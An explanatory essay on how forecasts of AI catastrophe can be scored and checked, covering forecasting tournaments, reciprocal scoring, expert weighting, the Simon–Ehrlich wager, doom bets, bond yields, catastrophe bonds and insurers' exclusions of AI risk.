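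General progress in AI was a poor test question because sceptics and worried participants expected nearly the same amount of it. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, but the two groups disagreed about what would follow. This helps explain why the surprising benchmark results of 2025 need not have moved the sceptics much. It also means that a forecaster's accuracy about AI capabilities is weak evidence that her estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

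Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics also thought their own estimates, though low, were worryingly high given the stakes.

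### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters quick feedback on questions that won't be resolved for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose randomly dividing very accurate forecasters into separate teams and paying each team for predicting the other's median forecast. If both teams have the same evidence and similar skill, each team's best guess about the other's forecast is its own honest estimate. For example, a team that thinks extinction has a 2% chance will expect the other team to estimate about 2%.

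Reciprocal scoring works only if everyone tries to find the right answer. Two teams could also earn perfect scores by agreeing in advance to say 5%, or by both picking the same familiar number without thinking. The researchers want rules that make such strategies impractical. They call the method a silver standard and say that people should trust it only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict real outcomes. They report that, on questions with known answers, reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated, at least in the short run.

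The harder problem arises when one forecaster knows something that others don't. Suppose a specialist has evidence that raises her own estimate from 2% to 10%, but she expects the other team, which hasn't seen it, to stay at 2%. Under a squared penalty she expects to lose nothing by saying 2% and 0.0064 by saying 10%, so the method rewards her for hiding what she knows. If everyone shares a mistaken belief, it rewards them all for repeating it, whether the belief is too alarming or too calm. Letting the teams exchange evidence before they forecast reduces the problem, but only if specialists can convince generalists, which they mostly could not do in the tournament.

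Random assignment also matters. A team of AI safety researchers paid to predict another such team would learn only what their field believes. If the other team were instead drawn from a mixed group of skilled forecasters, researchers who overestimated how widely others shared their worries would lose money.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to decide which experts to listen to. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and the melting of ice sheets. They ask each expert about quantities in her field whose true values they know but she does not. For each quantity, she gives a low, a middle and a high value. She chooses the low and high values so that she thinks there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

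The analysts then compute two scores. The calibration score measures how likely her results would be if her stated probabilities were accurate. With ten test questions, about one true value should fall outside her ranges. If five do, her score is close to zero, because a well calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise she could avoid misses by giving absurdly wide ones. Her weight in the combined estimate is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight.

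The method gives a careful but little-known expert more influence than a famous but overconfident one, which would correct some of the distortion from fame. It is much less useful against an expert who exaggerates only her forecasts of catastrophe, because she has no incentive to exaggerate on the test questions and her score would not reveal the bias. Weighting by accuracy would also have barely changed the tournament's combined estimates of extinction, because participants who were accurate on the 38 resolved questions gave roughly the same estimates as those who weren't.

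### A panel that keeps a record

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Over time the panel should produce the scored forecasts that AI risk research most lacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, concludes that forecasts about human-level AI cannot yet be calibrated because too few of them have known outcomes.

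The tenth wave, the latest published, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
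| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Under rapid progress, the experts also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate, but expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat. In the previous wave, the same panel had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Panel members who wanted only to sound alarmed would have had little reason to forecast ten extra years of life. The answers fit better with people who expect rapid AI progress to bring large changes, both good and bad.

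Asking the same question repeatedly lets researchers check forecasters before outcomes are known. A forecaster who reasons well should not be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast, so a group that keeps raising its estimates was probably too slow to react. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. One revision could be a sensible response to news, so several more are needed to show a habit of reacting too slowly.

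Some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Earlier, the experts had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and an OpenAI model did so in September 2026. But early answers like this one can distort a record, because the panel's other questions about 2040 are still open.

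Small details in a question can also decide who was right. In the ninth wave, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because the company had already released the models.

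Other questions are about the panel itself. For example, the institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a given scenario. It first reported the average answer, 23% in one case, as the probability that the scenario would happen. But a forecaster can expect 23% of the panel to choose a scenario without thinking it has a 23% chance of happening, and the institute corrected the wording after online critics pointed this out. Like reciprocal scoring, such questions measure what experts will believe, which is useful only if those beliefs turn out to be right.

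### Small probabilities and short records

Scores are least informative for the small probabilities on which experts and superforecasters disagree most. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, the AI specialists' 3% forecast will get a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will get 0.00001. Anna's and Ben's penalties differed by far more on each of their five questions. A scorer would need to see 99 independent dangers, each given a 3% chance, all fail to occur before concluding that the 3% forecasts were too high.

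People's estimates of such small probabilities also seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, alongside examples of very unlikely events, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Employees of the institute expect the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but even a thousandfold difference would exceed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

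AI systems can at least lengthen the records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. An AI system can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and it has no job or reputation to protect. But it has learned from human writing, including its exaggerations. Alexander also notes that researchers still have to find out how its skill declines on less ordinary questions, and the question of extinction by 2100 is extremely unusual.

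The tournament's next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superhuman AI, will say by then that human-level AI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he says so, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but a sceptic could still accept that such AI exists and deny that it will kill anyone. If he doesn't, the experts' penalty will be 0.0081, too small to count against them.

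## Can bets, markets and insurance correct forecasts of catastrophe?

Forecasting tournaments are voluntary, and people who do badly in them lose little except reputation, whereas a bet costs the loser money. An expert who believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance but announces 20% would expect to lose money if she had to bet at the odds she announced. Simon wanted his opponents to face that test, so in 1980, the year of his *Science* article, he offered to bet against them.

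### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Simon let the other side choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and bet that the prices would fall after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period from September 1980 to September 1990. On paper, they bought 200 dollars' worth of each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than 1,000 dollars at the end of the period, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

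The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper. According to the chart site Voronoi, the real prices of tungsten and tin fell by more than 60% and that of copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper. Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. (These falls average about a third, so the cheque was presumably in 1990 dollars, about 1,580 of which had the value of 1,000 in 1980.)

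Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, applied the bet between Simon and Ehrlich to all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for his side.

This does not show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 99 periods overlap and cover only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier decade-by-decade check of the twentieth century, in which Simon won five of the ten decades and would also have won a single bet on the whole century. Ehrlich's average return also depends heavily on the commodity boom of the 2000s. It was 10.5% in Kiel and colleagues' 2009 draft, which stopped at 2007. Adding the period from 1998 to 2008 raised it to 12.8%, which implies that this period alone returned more than 200%.

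Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, treat Simon's side of the wager as a short sale, a trade that profits when an asset's price falls. Ehrlich's side could lose at most 1,000 dollars, if the metals became worthless, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. He would have lost over 2,000 dollars in a decade like 1998–2008. He could have reduced that risk by insisting on a much longer list of materials, since the prices of a few metals can jump for reasons unrelated to population.

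One bet is weak evidence for a theory. If the five metals had a 60% chance of becoming cheaper under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, Simon's win would multiply the odds in favour of his theory by only 1.5. Metal prices also depend on recessions and cartels. Tin became cheaper partly because an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985. And the bet did not test Ehrlich's best-known forecast, which was about famine.

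People also bet only on terms that suit them. In 1995 Ehrlich and Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all, according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. One was that 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994, which turned out to be true. Simon objected that the proposed indicators did not measure human well-being, which was what he had predicted would improve. In 1996 he made a standing offer to bet a week's or month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, with the other side choosing the trend, the country and the year. Each side offered bets on trends it expected to go its way, and the two may have agreed about where most of those trends were heading.

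### Why a market misprices extinction

A market could combine the bets of thousands of people, but its prices match probabilities only if a dollar is worth as much to the winners as to the losers. After a catastrophe it may not be. Suppose a contract costs P now and pays one dollar if a catastrophe happens by a certain date. Let q be the probability of the catastrophe and u the value of a dollar afterwards, as a fraction of its value if nothing happens. A buyer gains 1 − P dollars, each worth u, if the catastrophe happens, and loses P if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when

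qu(1 − P) = (1 − q)P,

which gives

P = qu/(qu + 1 − q).

If the risk is 10% and money keeps a tenth of its value after the catastrophe, the contract's price is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. This is the same formula as for the weighted Brier score, with u, the fraction of its value that money keeps, as the weight. For extinction u is zero, so the contract is worthless even to a trader who is certain that everyone will die. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying forecasters while they are still alive.

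Outsiders cannot work out the risk q from the price unless they know u. A price of 1.1% is consistent with a 1.1% risk if u = 1, meaning the disaster leaves money as useful as before, a 10% risk if u = 0.1, or a 53% risk if u = 0.01. Since u includes the chance that the exchange and the banks survive to pay, traders may disagree about u as much as about the risk.

Prediction markets can overprice catastrophes that are years away. A trader who is sure that a catastrophe will not happen within ten years could buy a contract that pays a dollar if it doesn't. But at a 5% interest rate, 61 cents in government bonds would also become a dollar in ten years, so she has no reason to pay more than 61 cents for the contract unless the exchange pays interest. The price of a bet on the catastrophe can therefore stay too high because correcting it is a poor investment.

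### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A pessimist can collect on a bet that the world will end if the optimist pays at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the 2000s. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky or his heirs must pay back 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

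At a 2% real interest rate, the 100 dollars would grow to 129 by 2030, after inflation. If p is the probability that the world ends by then, Yudkowsky expects to repay 200 × (1 − p), which equals 129 when p is about 35%. At these terms, a pessimist expects to gain only if his probability is above 35%, and an optimist only if his is below. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a forecast that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting.

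Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is poor evidence that he put the probability of catastrophe above 35%. He commented under Caplan's post that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he hoped to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same comments how the bet differed from an ordinary loan. A mortgage also goes unpaid if everyone dies. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, so the bet is informative only if it offers the pessimist better terms than a bank would.

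Other readers pointed out that Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to pay. Suppose that, if the world survives, there is a 20% chance that the pessimist has forgotten, gone broke or changed his mind. The optimist then gains only if he thinks the probability of doom is below 19%, while a pessimist who fully intends to pay still gains only if he thinks it is above 35%. Someone who expects the world to end also has little reason to save for the repayment. The optimist could ask for collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up 200 dollars to receive 100 has less to spend, which defeats the purpose of the bet.

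In 2026 Greg Colbourn took 250 dollars on the same terms, with 500 due at the start of 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even probability is about 46%. Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years between the two bets. The shortage of takers fits what most worried experts say they believe, since even the 25% median at the Summit on Existential Security is too low to make either bet attractive.

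A bet on an economic boom is easier to arrange, because people will still be alive to settle it. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked 60,000 dollars against 240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033, so a recovery from a slump won't count. At these odds the break-even probability seems to be 20%, but it rises to 33% if a dollar would be worth half as much to MacAskill's side in such a rich economy. Caplan made a broader bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will have had dramatic effects, good or bad, by 2044 (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

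### Interest rates as a forecast

These bets involve a few hundred people's savings at most, while the market for government bonds involves trillions of dollars. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices should already reflect whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest, so expecting either outcome should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

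In the simplest model of this kind, the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, the rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. High real rates tended to precede high growth over the next ten to twenty years. The periods overlap, as in the study of Simon's bet, so the data points are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge. They found similar results using survey data on expected inflation from 89 countries. The link with extinction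 is harder to test.

Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument online in January 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. That is a reasonable argument against a high chance of doom or explosive growth in the near future. It is a much weaker argument against the estimates that critics usually call alarmist. In the simple model, a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly until 2100 adds 0.14 percentage points to the real rate, and a 1% chance adds 0.01. Bond yields often move by more than the difference between those two figures in a week.

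Traders also have little reason to correct such an error. A commenter on a companion piece, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, wrote that a bank will pay analysts to find a mispriced share, but nobody will pay them to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. An investor who fears the world will end can save less, but one person's spending does not move world interest rates. She could bet that rates will rise, but she will profit only if other investors become worried in time for her to spend the money.

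The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI leads to products that do not exist yet, such as a drug that adds twenty years of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) concludes that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

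*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares American bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected human-level AI sooner. Under the simple model, yields should have risen if investors had become more afraid of extinction. Taken literally, the results mean that each release reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about a tenth of a percentage point, or nearly three points over all 30. Andrews and Farboodi doubt figures that large and discuss other explanations. For example, good news about AI may enrich people who save much of their wealth, and their savings would push yields down.

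This research has led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" after an early version, because lower yields suggest that investors expect less growth or are less afraid. The July 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets unrelated to AI. Since the indicator can support both answers, it is not yet much use for checking an expert's estimate.

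Real rates have since risen. The American ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield passed 3% in August for the first time in about 25 years (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year yield's rise happens to be about what the simple model would predict if investors had gone from ignoring extinction to giving it a 10% chance within ten years, roughly Hubinger's estimate.

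Fear of AI is probably not the cause. The two-year yield rose by 1.34 points over the same year and the ten-year yield by 0.96, which is more typical when investors expect the central bank to raise rates. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) dates the year's low to 27 February, six months before the September warnings. Halperin also thinks AI companies are pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In March he thought rates were still within their historical range.

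In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the longer rise since 2020 in the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their estimates of this rate rose by about one percentage point in total, but fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI news. The study ends in 2025, so it does not cover this year's rise.

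### Why pessimists don't trade on their beliefs

The economist Tyler Cowen, who publicised the interest-rate argument in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), has repeatedly asked people who expect AI to kill everyone whether they have bet against the stock market. Caplan makes a similar challenge, and has never met anyone with that expectation who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years.

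Betting against shares is a poor way to profit from a forecast of extinction. The trade pays only if prices fall while the trader is alive, so she has to be right about when other investors will get scared as well as about the danger. If AI companies prosper until the end, she loses money. Challenging a forecaster to make this bet works better if she predicts a visible disaster before extinction, such as an AI-caused financial crash, because she could then collect.

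Borrowing can pay off even if nobody else comes to fear a catastrophe, but it rarely does at the probabilities most worried experts give. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is worth about one percentage point of interest a year to a borrower. If a bank charges her three points more than her savings earn, borrowing pays only if she thinks the ten-year chance is above 26%. She might also prefer to keep her savings for the more likely future in which she survives, or give the money to people trying to prevent the disaster. Failing to borrow is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't believe her forecast, unless she forecasts near-certain extinction within a few years.

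### Catastrophe bonds

Markets price disasters much better when people who bet correctly can spend their winnings. An insurer or government worried about hurricanes can sell a catastrophe bond. Investors' money goes into a safe account, usually for about three years. If a hurricane of a specified strength hits a specified area, the insurer or government keeps the money. Otherwise investors get it back, having earned extra interest for taking the risk.

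Scientists' estimates matter to both investors and issuers, because investors lose money if the models understate the risk and issuers overpay if the models overstate it. But the extra interest on a catastrophe bond is higher than the chance of loss, because investors also want a reward for the possibility of a sudden large loss. A bond with a 2% yearly chance of total loss might pay 6% above the safe rate, so reading the 6% as the chance of loss would overstate the risk threefold. That reward can change even when the risk of a hurricane doesn't. It rose sharply after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, when investors had less money to offer.

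These bonds also need a precise definition of the disaster. Jamaica's 150-million-dollar bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, because the air pressure had not fallen low enough, but it paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, had such elaborate conditions that they did not pay out for covid-19 until the spring of 2020, when the virus had already reached most of the world, and the bank did not replace them.

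### When insurers withdraw

An insurer that overstates a risk loses customers to cheaper rivals, and one that understates it may go bankrupt, as about ten did after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992. These incentives work for house fires and car crashes, where insurers have long records and customers don't all claim at once.

Insurers withdraw when many claims would come at once or when nobody can estimate the probability of a loss. Most American home insurance excludes war, nuclear accidents and floods, and the federal government has sold flood insurance since 1968. After the attacks of September 2001, many reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed the next year to share losses from future attacks. The reinsurers withdrew because they could not price another attack or afford several, so their withdrawal did not mean they thought one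 was likely. Regulation can also lead insurers to withdraw. When State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California in 2023, state rules were limiting how far insurers could raise prices to match the risk of wildfire.

Even an insurer willing to cover the worst disasters would underprice them, making the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose it has $10 billion and faces a 1% chance of a disaster. Its expected loss is $100 million whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it cannot lose more than it has. A premium based on that expected loss would leave out 99% of the damage from the trillion-dollar disaster.

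In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from policies they sell to companies. They worried that one faulty model used by thousands of firms could produce thousands of claims at once. If they instead sold cover for AI accidents up to a fixed sum, the premiums would provide a market estimate of the risk of smaller disasters, those after which courts and banks could still settle claims.
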